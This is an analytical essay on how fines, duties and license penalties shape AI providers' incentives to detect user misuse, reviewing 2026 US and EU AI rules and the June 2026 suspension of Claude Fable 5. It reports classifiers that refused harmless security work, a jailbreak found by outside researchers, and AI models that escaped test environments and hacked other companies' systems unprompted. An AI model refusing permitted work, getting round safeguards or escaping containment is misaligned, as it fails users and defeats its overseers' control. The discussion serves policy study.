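*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) separates two effects of a search on the fines a firm expects to pay. The search deters some wrongdoing, which lowers the expected fines, but exposes more of the rest, which raises them. In the paper's example, monitoring reduces the number of wrongdoers from five to three but raises the chance of detection from one in five to one in two, so the firm expects to pay one and a half fines instead of one. In the fraud example, with 400 cases left, the search would lower the number of fines only if the authorities learned of fewer than one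 case in eight.

Even when a search reduces the provider's fines, the saving can be tiny compared with the harm it prevents. Suppose a search prevents 910 frauds and leaves 90, of which the authorities learn of 45. The provider saves five fines, or $5 million, so it would refuse to spend $6 million on the search.

The argument requires only a substantial risk that the firm's findings will reach the authorities. Prosecutors can subpoena records when they already suspect something, and employees may have a duty to report what they know or may earn a reward for it. Arlen and Kraakman give the example of Princeton Newport, a securities firm. The government used the firm's trading records to identify possible illegal trades by an employee, and later found evidence against the firm in the firm's own documents and recordings of traders' telephone calls.

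The provider would do best to announce a search and not carry it out. If the fraudsters believed the announcement, 400 cases would remain, the authorities would learn of 5% of them, and the provider would pay only 20 fines. Arlen and Kraakman call this a credibility problem. Wrongdoers who can't observe the search can work out that the firm has no reason to keep its promise, so they may ignore the announcement even if the firm does intend to search.

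Unlike an employee, who may stay honest for fear of detection, a fraudster may move to a rival provider. The first provider pays the same whether fraudsters stop or move, but if all 600 missing frauds have moved, its search has protected nobody. This is a reason to impose a search requirement on all providers at the same time.

### Penalizing the missing search

A duty-based penalty removes the disadvantage of searching, because a firm that searches adequately pays no fines for what it finds. If an adequate search costs $20 million a year, the provider in the example pays only that amount, however many frauds its investigators uncover, instead of the $50 million in fines it would pay without the search.

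Arlen and Kraakman see a drawback in excusing firms that search adequately. Such a firm pays nothing for the wrongs that remain, so it has little reason to prevent them by other means. An AI provider might keep offering anonymous free trials, for example, even if these attracted most of the fraudsters. Arlen and Kraakman therefore prefer a mixed rule, under which every firm pays something for each known wrong, but a firm that neglected to police pays much more.

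The formula *h*/*p* gives both penalties. If each fraud does $50,000 of harm, a provider that does not search pays $50,000 / 0.05, or $1 million, for each known case. A provider that searches adequately pays $50,000 / 0.5, or $100,000, for each. The penalties for its 200 known cases total $20 million, and the search costs another $20 million.

| Rule | Provider's total cost without a search | Provider's total cost with a search |
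|---|---|---|
| $1 million for every known case | $50 million | $220 million |
| $1 million for every known case, but only if the search is inadequate | $50 million | $20 million |
| $1 million for every known case, reduced to $100,000 if the search is adequate | $50 million | $40 million |

Under the mixed rule, the provider would pay up to $30 million for the search, which equals the harm the search prevents (600 frauds at $50,000 each). The provider therefore searches when the search is worth its cost to society, assuming the prevented frauds don't reappear elsewhere.

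This requires a court or regulator to decide what counts as an adequate search. Firms will search too little if the standard is too low and too much if it is too high. Uncertainty about the standard can also distort their behavior, even when the decisions are right on average. Arlen and Kraakman expect courts to have more trouble judging human effort than installed equipment, such as cameras or tape recorders. Similarly, an inspector can more easily confirm that a classifier runs on every conversation than that reviewers read the flagged ones carefully. Arlen and Kraakman still prefer a duty to simple strict liability as a way to induce monitoring, because even a badly drafted duty will produce some, while strict liability may produce none.

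Courts usually examine a firm's monitoring after a wrong has come to light, which saves effort. Arlen and Kraakman note that this approach fails when liability for the wrong would already bankrupt the firm, since an extra penalty for poor monitoring then takes nothing more from it. They suggest the government may then need to inspect monitoring programs periodically and penalize bad ones before it finds any wrong. Such inspections work less well for investigating and reporting, because an inspector can generally judge how a firm handles a case only if there has been one.

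Another possible solution is to bar the authorities from using a firm's own findings against it. By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had a privilege of this kind for companies' environmental audits. Arlen and Kraakman are skeptical. They doubt that firms would trust officials to ignore what they had learned if the privilege covered only the firm. A privilege that covers everyone also protects the people who committed the wrong, so prosecutors could not use an AI provider's records about the fraud ring to convict the ring.

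### Paying less for a reported case

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) analyzes a discount for offenders who report themselves. Suppose the full fine is $1 million and the chance of having to pay it is 5%. An offender who is indifferent to risk will report himself if the penalty for reporting is no more than $50,000. Setting it at $50,000 makes the offense no more attractive than before, because the expected cost is the same. The government saves money because it doesn't have to investigate people who have reported themselves, and offenders who dislike risk avoid the uncertainty.

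In this model the offender knows what he has done, but an AI provider usually doesn't know about a fraud until it searches. A discount large enough to make a provider report a known case may be too small to make it look for unknown ones.

After a search, the provider's own records make the authorities more likely to find out about a case. If that chance is 50% and the penalty for an unreported case is $1 million, the provider will report the case for any penalty below $500,000. Suppose its managers expect a search to cost $20 million and lead to 200 reports. With a penalty just under $500,000 per report, searching would cost nearly $120 million in total, while not searching would cost $50 million. To make the search worthwhile, the penalty for a reported case has to be below $150,000, a discount of more than 85%.

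American experience suggests that governments tend to reduce penalties too little to encourage companies to detect and report their own crimes. Since 1991, federal sentencing guidelines have reduced the fines of convicted companies that had effective compliance programs, reported their own crimes or cooperated with investigators. Arlen (2012), in *The Failure of the Organizational Sentencing Guidelines*, argues that these reductions are too small to offset the greater chance of punishment that a company creates by taking such steps. The percentage reductions are smallest for large firms whose managers were involved in the crime, although the government has the most trouble finding these crimes by itself. She points to evidence that crimes by publicly held companies lasted as long after the guidelines as before. This is consistent with companies not detecting and reporting more, though the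 length of a crime measures that only indirectly.

The Justice Department went further than the guidelines in 1999, when Eric Holder, then deputy attorney general, encouraged prosecutors to consider not charging companies that had behaved well after a crime. Prosecutors came to rely on agreements under which a company pays a penalty and accepts conditions but avoids conviction. Arlen regards these agreements as a much stronger incentive than the reduced fines, but she does not want companies to have a legal right to them. In an interview, Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*, she supported such agreements but opposed a defense based on having a compliance program.

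When users commit the misuse, a government could waive the penalty entirely for cases that a provider reports promptly. This is easier to justify than waiving it for a company that reports its own pollution, because the provider didn't commit the misuse itself. But if the penalty for not reporting stayed high, a cautious provider would also report people it only faintly suspected.

### A license compared with a fine

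Suppose an AI business is worth $20 billion, and its owners think that if they neglect detection, they have a 0.1% chance each year of losing the license. Their expected loss is $20 million a year. A 20% chance of a $300 million fine is an expected loss of $60 million. If an adequate detection program costs $50 million and removes the risk completely, it is worth buying to avoid the fine but not to avoid losing the license. Losing the license would cost about 67 times as much as the fine, but the owners think the fine is 200 times as likely.

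Small differences in a very low probability can change the result. If the owners put the chance of losing the license at 0.3% instead of 0.1%, the expected loss rises to $60 million, which is enough to justify the program. The owners have to guess this probability because there is no long record of revoked AI licenses to estimate it from.

Owners may also dislike risk, as Becker's analysis allows. Many people would pay more than $20 million to avoid a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a $20 billion company, just as homeowners pay more for fire insurance than they can expect to claim. For such owners, the license threat is a stronger incentive than the expected loss of $20 million implies, but a manager who expects to leave in two years may care less about it than the owners do.

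The fine gives the provider less reason to run the program if detection doesn't remove all the risk. If the program lowers the chance of a $300 million fine only from 20% to 5%, it saves the provider 15% of $300 million, or $45 million, on average, so it is no longer worth spending $50 million on.

Penalties can deter through shame as well as money. In *Deterring Corporate Crime*, Arlen and Kornhauser (2022) include the condemnation that a law expresses among the things that deter people inside companies. They argue that this too requires governments to detect misconduct reliably, so it does not make a penalty effective if nobody expects it.

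### Arthur Andersen and the fear of closing a large firm

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. The Justice Department investigated Andersen for destroying documents about Enron. After plea negotiations broke down, prosecutors charged the firm with a single count of obstructing justice (Brickey, 2003, *Andersen's Fall from Grace*). A jury convicted it in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but Brickey had described the firm as "all but gone" in 2003. More than 80,000 employees lost their jobs, according to Notre Dame Magazine.

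Markoff (2013) argues in *Arthur Andersen and the Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty* that corporate convictions have not had the terrible consequences people assumed. Many people had concluded that the government should avoid convicting large companies. Their usual reasoning, summarized in Corporate Crime Reporter's *The Myth of the Corporate Death Penalty*, was that a conviction could put a company out of business, cost shareholders millions and leave thousands of people without work. Markoff also argues that plea agreements can impose compliance programs just as well as agreements that avoid conviction. He wants the Justice Department to prosecute more companies and use the stronger deterrent it has.

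Markoff may be right about convictions, although prosecutors choose which companies to charge and may have spared the ones most likely to collapse. His argument applies much less to revoking a license, because a convicted company can often keep trading, while one that loses its only license has to stop.

Andersen's collapse may also be less relevant to other industries than to accounting. An auditor sells its reputation for honesty, and one former employee told Notre Dame Magazine that notoriety had put the firm out of business. An AI provider depends less on such a reputation.

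If a provider neglects its search despite the threat of closure, closing it will not undo the neglect and will hurt harmless users and staff. The regulator then has good reasons to settle for less, as Victoria did with Crown. A provider that foresees this will take the threat less seriously from the start. The 0.1% chance of closure in the license example therefore depends on the $20 billion, because closure is unlikely partly due to the damage it would do. Becker's reluctant juries present the same difficulty.

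### Penalties a regulator would be willing to use

Supporters of license penalties can reply that a regulator could use a milder penalty than revocation, such as suspending the license briefly, forbidding the provider to take new customers, or restricting one product. The suspension of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, in June 2026 affected only that model. Some of these penalties let existing customers keep working, so the regulator has less reason to hesitate to impose them.

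Suppose a three-month ban on new customers would cost the provider $500 million in profit, and its owners believe neglecting detection carries a 15% chance of such a ban. The expected loss is $75 million, which is more than the $50 million cost of the program and nearly four times the expected loss from the threat to revoke the license. Unlike a one-time fine, a restriction can also last until the provider passes an inspection, which makes delay expensive.

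The behavior of American prosecutors gives this reply some support. Arlen reports that a growing number of them respond to compliance failures with smaller penalties, direct orders and outside monitoring, and rely less on threatening very large sanctions. This suggests that officials find moderate measures easier to use, but it isn't evidence that companies detect more crime as a result.

Moderate penalties may be too small to motivate detection. At the same 15% chance, a three-month ban that cost the provider $100 million would have an expected cost of only $15 million, less than the cost of the detection program. A regulator would have to find restrictions that hurt the provider but are tolerable for its users, which is hard when the provider earns its money by serving those users.

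### Models of investment in AI safety

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI industry in which one provider supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider first decides how much to spend on making the model safer, then bargains with each business over a fee. The businesses then decide how much to spend on further safety training before competing for customers. Chatbot errors cost the businesses money, for example by damaging their reputations, and more safety training makes errors rarer.

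Tsoy finds that competition generally leads the businesses to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The provider may spend too little, because the fees do not cover all the benefits that a safer model brings to others. Minimum safety requirements increase spending on safety, whether they apply to the provider or to the businesses. Strict rules also reduce profits, which might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

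In a similar model, Laufer and colleagues (2025) found that weak safety regulation could reduce investment in safety. Tsoy does not find this, and attributes the difference to how the earlier model treats safety costs and to its lack of competition and bargaining among the businesses.

Neither result transfers directly to misuse detection. Tsoy's model deals with smaller errors, excludes catastrophic risks, and represents safety as training data rather than as a search for criminals among the users. A provider's incentive to detect misuse is probably weaker than its incentive to prevent errors, because a travel agency that suffers from a chatbot's mistakes will pay the provider for a safer model, while nobody in the gold-trading case would pay it for better detection.

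## What AI providers can lose under the laws and bills of 2026

A provider that never looked for the gold-trading ring would risk little under the main American and European AI rules of 2026. Several of these rules let a government stop a model, or would if they became law, but mostly because of what the model can do or has done without instructions. The fines are mostly for missing documents and unreported incidents. The European Union's AI Act comes closest to penalizing poor detection, though only for misuse that could do harm on a very large scale.

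| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What a provider can lose | Who decides | Main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release reviews under Executive Order 14409 | In use | A wide release | Federal officials | Hacking ability |
| MONITOR Act | Bill | Approval to release a model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | Evaluation before release |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Bill | Use of a model for up to 90 days, renewable; $1 million a day | Commerce secretary; attorneys general | Imminent catastrophe; missing framework, audit or report |
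| FRONTIER Act, November version | Bill | Use of a model | Commerce Department | Dangerous model |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft | Release of a model; civil penalties | Commerce secretary | Unacceptable danger; breach of federal safety standards |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Operation of a model; up to $20 million a day | Homeland Security secretary | Catastrophic incident; no means of shutdown |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | Fines | State authorities | Missing documents or incident reports |
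| EU AI Act | Commission's powers in force since August 2026 | Access to the EU market; up to 3% of turnover | European Commission | Breach of duties; serious large-scale risk |

The federal bills will lapse unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and their sponsors will probably have to reintroduce them.

### Release reviews that critics call licensing

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order gave three agencies, including the National Security Agency, 60 days to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). The tests set the threshold at which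 a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers.

The order expressly does not authorize any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the government created a licensing system anyway. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. In July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch.

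The administration can reply that OpenAI agreed to the request, but OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products and had little reason to test whether it could refuse.

The critics mainly object to the government having power without published rules. The Center for American Progress warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favored competitor release its own. It accepts that the government may need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily, but wants Congress to attach conditions such as disclosure and court review. In October, Conner noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) that the framework was still unpublished and that it was unclear which models would be covered. Conner also wrote the earlier article, so the two count as one critic's view.

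The reviews make the threat of a penalty more believable, because the government has shown that it will interrupt a leading company's business. They do much less to encourage providers to detect misuse, because hiring fifty investigators doesn't change a model's score on a hacking test. If the unpublished framework also contains a standard for monitoring users, a provider without access to the framework cannot try to meet that standard.

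### Approval before release

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime, under which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model and independent organizations would verify the models' safety. In effect, the bill would put the government's current practice into law.

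Approval before release suits dangers that a test can reveal in advance, such as a model's skill at designing weapons. Most misuse detection happens after release. At launch, a provider can show the regulator its classifiers and its plans for investigators, but it has not yet caught anyone misusing the new model. A casino license, by contrast, is permission to keep operating, so the regulator can look at how the casino handled last year's customers.

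A regulator could get some of the same effect by reviewing how a provider monitored its previous model before approving the next one. Leading providers release new models often, so poor monitoring could soon delay a launch. The bill's general structure allows such a review, but does not by itself make detection a condition of approval.

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have drafted the SAFE AI Act, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the current bills. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill's outline also includes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline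 For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would cover an AI agent that broke into a company's network without being told to, but not the gold-trading ring, whose members got the messages they asked for.

Officials could still write a monitoring requirement into the federal safety standards, and this seems the most likely way for the SAFE AI Act to affect detection. It would take time, though. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most other measures would take effect 18 months after the law passed, which would be the second half of 2028 if it passed in early 2027.

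### What the FRONTIER Act would require providers to look for

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan announced the first version of the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require large developers to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. Under the bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the framework must cover, among other things, tests for dangerous capabilities, decisions about release, protection of the model's files and responses to serious incidents. The bill does not list monitoring users among the required topics. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, which goes through the whole bill, does not include a duty to monitor users either.

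The requirement to identify and respond to critical safety incidents might create a narrow duty. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Only certain kinds of incident qualify. Help with a biological or cyber weapon counts if the information was not publicly available. Theft "by false pretense", which could describe the ring's fraud, counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The ring's supervisors read the reports every evening, so their fraud would fall outside the definition even if they stole $2 billion.

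The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes the words "single incident," so it would treat 20,000 thefts of $50,000 each by unsupervised AI agents as separate small incidents, even though they total $1 billion. An earlier federal draft, the Great American AI Act, left those words out of its definition, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under that wording, a regulator could perhaps have added the thefts together.

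A company could also create a duty for itself by promising in its framework to monitor accounts for weapons work. If it broke that promise, it would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. One violation that lasted a year could cost $365 million, far more than the hypothetical $40 million detection program, so this duty-based penalty would be large enough to be a useful incentive. But the company chooses what to promise beyond the minimum, and its lawyers can foresee what a broad promise could cost. A new under secretary of commerce would set the minimum requirements and could try to add monitoring, though the Office of Rep. Trahan describes the rulemaking power as narrow.

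The July bill's strongest sanction is an emergency order, which would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Disobeying the order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $900 million for a single violation that lasted 90 days.

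If a large developer discovered that a customer was using its model to design a pathogen, and the case met the bill's definition, it would have to report the risk, and the report could lead to an order against the model. A rival that had not looked for misuse would have nothing to report, which gives developers a reason not to look. The bill weakens this incentive because the secretary would normally have to give notice and a chance to fix the problem first, and a developer that had already banned the customer could make a good case against an order. But the order would still depend on the danger, regardless of how well the developer had searched for misuse.

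*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power attached. That description fits if visibility means seeing what developers do, but the bill would do little to make developers monitor their users. It would let officials revoke the licenses of outside auditors, but no other licenses.

The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. In the announcement from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters supported uniform standards in place of a "fifty-state patchwork". Trahan's revised version, from November, would let stronger state laws stand, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor. Hashim and colleagues report that it keeps a federal power to block dangerous models but has no binding federal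 safety standards. States would therefore have more freedom to require misuse detection under the November version, though the July version might also have let them require it, because it preserved state rules about how companies deploy AI and how people use it.

### A switch for suspending accounts

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July, days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, another AI company. The bill would require companies to be able to take steps such as cutting off users, suspending risky accounts or uses, and shutting the system down completely (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). The bill, which would amend the Homeland Security Act, would also require companies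 to report certain incidents and preserve records of what the system did.

A provider could meet the account requirement with a button and a few trained employees. Somebody would have to notice the ring's thirty accounts before suspending them, but the listed duties don't include looking for risky accounts. The preserved records would help investigators after an incident, when they already knew what to search for.

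A missed fraud would not lead to a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a covered incident, such as loss of control or unintended conduct that caused a specified amount of harm. Penalties would be up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order. The ability to suspend accounts or uses would also make it practical for officials to restrict only part of a service.

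### State laws and a $1 million fine

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law and a similar one in Illinois, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the three laws concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such requirement in any state.

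None of the three works like a gambling license. In California, a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish its framework, breaks that framework or does not report a critical safety incident. New York's maximum for a first violation is the same. The law treats a company as large if its annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so even the smallest such company takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours.

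The Future of Privacy Forum notes that state definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property. A provider may therefore have nothing to report if it finds a weapons plot early and stops it, and if it misses the plot, it may learn of the incident from the news.

In September 2026 OpenAI was accused of breaking SB 53, in an early test of the law. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalty. Critics can publish an accusation but can't make the company pay, so what other developers learn from the episode depends on whether the attorney general is willing to act. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices in implementing the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The publicity may well matter more to OpenAI than a $1 million fine, but neither gives it much reason to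 hire investigators, because SB 53 doesn't impose a general duty to look for misuse.

### The European Commission's power over market access

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. Losing access to the EU market would hurt a provider much as losing a license would, although the EU does not license these models.

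The duties that the penalty enforces also come closer to requiring detection. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm, which would rarely include ordinary fraud. They must also keep track of serious incidents, and companies that sign the accompanying code of practice commit to monitoring their models after release. A provider that ignored signs that users were developing weapons could therefore be in breach before an attack happened.

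So far the Commission seems more concerned with models than with their users. It plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report (2026). Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems without any customer asking them to.

### Who falls outside

Most of the American rules apply to developers, and the July FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a large enough model. A company that only rents servers and runs someone else's open-weight model would not qualify, even if the gold-trading ring became its customer and it held the conversations and card numbers. Unlike a duty for developers, a detection duty for everyone who runs a model for other people would cover this company.

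Firms can also fall below the size thresholds. Under the July bill, a frontier developer has to publish a framework only if it had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months. It faces ongoing outside assessment only if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. The Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. These thresholds spare small firms the cost of compliance, but they also exempt the firms that, according to Shavell's analysis, liability deters least.

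The threshold for computing power may exclude models from the largest companies too. The July bill covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and California's law uses the same figure. But Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year took fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic could still be a frontier developer because of its larger models, but its framework would not have to cover models below the threshold. The bill would let officials raise the threshold as technology changed, but gives them no power to lower it. The European threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations.

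The laws and bills can also apply to foreign providers. The July bill covers companies that operate in interstate or foreign commerce, so it could cover a Chinese company with American customers. The European rules apply to any provider that offers a model in the EU. Enforcement is harder, because a company with no American office or bank account can ignore an American fine. It is harder still for open-weight models. The July bill treats the release of a model's weights as a change that can require a new risk assessment, but nobody can suspend the copies after the release.

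### Whether misuse would move

Criminals who expect a well-monitored provider to catch them can move to one of these services or run a model themselves. If they all did so, a detection duty would reduce honest users' privacy without preventing any crime. It could even hinder police, who would lose the records that OpenAI or Anthropic now holds.

The usual reply is that the strongest models are still available only through their makers' services. The Center for American Progress says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, but that the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports a December 2026 comparison in which Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight model, passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which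 passed 85%. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on two coding tests, so the best alternative to a monitored American service may be closer than Ergo's score implies.

A gap of 20 percentage points matters more for long jobs. If a break-in requires five tasks in a row, each as hard as those in Amazon's test, a model that passes 85% of such tasks completes the whole break-in 44% of the time, while one that passes 65% completes it 12% of the time. This assumes that the tasks are independent and that nobody corrects the model's mistakes. A skilled hacker would correct some of them, but an attacker who had to give up the stronger model would still lose some capability.

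The gold-trading ring would lose very little by switching to a much weaker model, which could still translate messages and write dating profiles. Convenience might keep the ring with a large provider, since a chatbot subscription requires no servers or technical staff. The Cambodian scammers in OpenAI's reports used ChatGPT even though they could have downloaded other models. But OpenAI can describe only the criminals it caught, so these cases don't show how many others had already switched to other models.

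For hacking and weapons work, the advantage of monitored models over open-weight models is temporary. When an open-weight model matches today's Claude, criminals will be able to use it unobserved. A detection duty could still delay them by some months, giving software makers time to repair flaws and governments time to prepare. The delay matters more for a model that can find new ways into a bank's network than for one that helps someone run a romance scam.

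## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, when most federal powers over AI models existed only in bills, the Commerce Department used export law to take Anthropic's two newest models off the market for more than two weeks. It let them return after Anthropic promised, among other things, to look for security risks and report malicious activity. This is the closest case to a license penalty on an AI provider. But it is an imperfect test of whether such penalties lead providers to detect misuse, because the order came after researchers found a weakness in the model's safeguards, and officials did not publicly complain that Anthropic had missed criminals among its users.

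### From release to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable, for the general public, blocks most requests that could help with hacking. Mythos has fewer restrictions and was available only to vetted organizations, for finding and repairing flaws in important software. Within two days, researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on June 11. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

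A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to withdraw both models, citing an unexplained threat to national security. A letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required a license before any foreign person could use either model, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

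The department's order had the same immediate effect on Anthropic as a license suspension, although Anthropic had no license to suspend. The department created a license requirement overnight, through a type of private letter that tells one company that a particular product now needs permission. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, calls the use of this power on an AI model novel. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely did not count as exporting it. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order, partly on the ground that it exceeded the government's legal authority.

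On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos to a group of trusted partners. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the group consisted of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable returned on July 1.

The penalty was large enough to matter to Anthropic. Investors had last valued the company at $965 billion, and it had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. If the suspension had reduced that value by even 1%, the owners would have lost almost $10 billion, about 240 times the $40 million yearly cost of the detection program in the earlier example.

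### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) puts the classifier's success rate at over 99%, but only for the one technique that Amazon reported, so the figure doesn't show how much misuse Anthropic catches in general. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. But in Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers, so the block may have changed little for this behavior except which model replies.

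Anthropic also announced a team to monitor the channels through which outsiders report jailbreaks around the clock. This is different from searching users' conversations for crime. The company also opened a program on HackerOne, a website where security researchers report flaws to companies.

Other promises related more directly to detecting misuse. Anthropic agreed to investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government, and share its threat reports with the government before publishing them. According to DW, Lutnick cited three commitments as grounds for lifting the order: Anthropic would proactively detect and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for present and future models, and report any malicious activity. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters report that Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke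 its commitments or if circumstances changed.

This is the nearest thing in American practice to a license condition on detection. The provider must both search and report, and it can lose its best product for neglecting either duty. It is weaker than a proper condition in two respects. The reported terms don't define an adequate search, so neither side could easily show whether Anthropic had made one. The government can also act when "circumstances change", so Anthropic could search diligently and still lose the model.

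A promise to report any malicious activity would, read literally, cover the gold-trading ring, but the technical work was all about hacking. Anthropic said in July that its hacking classifiers don't cover fraud and scams, though it has separate classifiers for some other harms. The ring could have kept translating its messages throughout June with a model the order didn't apply to.

The criminals Anthropic caught were mostly using those other models. Its September threat report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one of the cases involved the cheaper Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In one of these, suspected Russian spies had AI agents rebuild their malware whenever security software recognized it. The exception was a distillation case on a Fable or Mythos-class model, so the order applied to the models on which Anthropic had found almost no misuse. Fable had been on sale for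 only about two months of the period the report covers. Its safeguards may have kept criminals away, criminals may have found the cheaper models good enough, or Anthropic may have missed them.

### Whether the extra false positives went away

Fable blocked a lot of harmless work even before the order. Anthropic had set its classifiers to stop many requests that were probably innocent so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who leads an offensive hacking research team at IBM, complained that the model refused anything tangentially related to security, including reading a blog post.

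Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but gave no figure for the increase. Within days of Fable's return, some users complained that coding tasks had become more restricted, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

Two months later the company loosened the safeguards. With Fable 5.1, released on September 1, users of its coding tool could expect around 60% fewer interventions per session from the hacking safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Part of the drop came from a change in the rules, because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. Suppose the old safeguards stepped in 100 times and the new ones 40 times. Some of the missing 60 would be mistakes that a better classifier avoids, and some would be requests that Anthropic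 had simply decided to permit. The company did not publish the split, so the figure can't show how much more accurate the classifier became. (Anthropic also announced an 85% fall for elementary biology and medical questions, but that came from a separate classifier that had nothing to do with the June order.)

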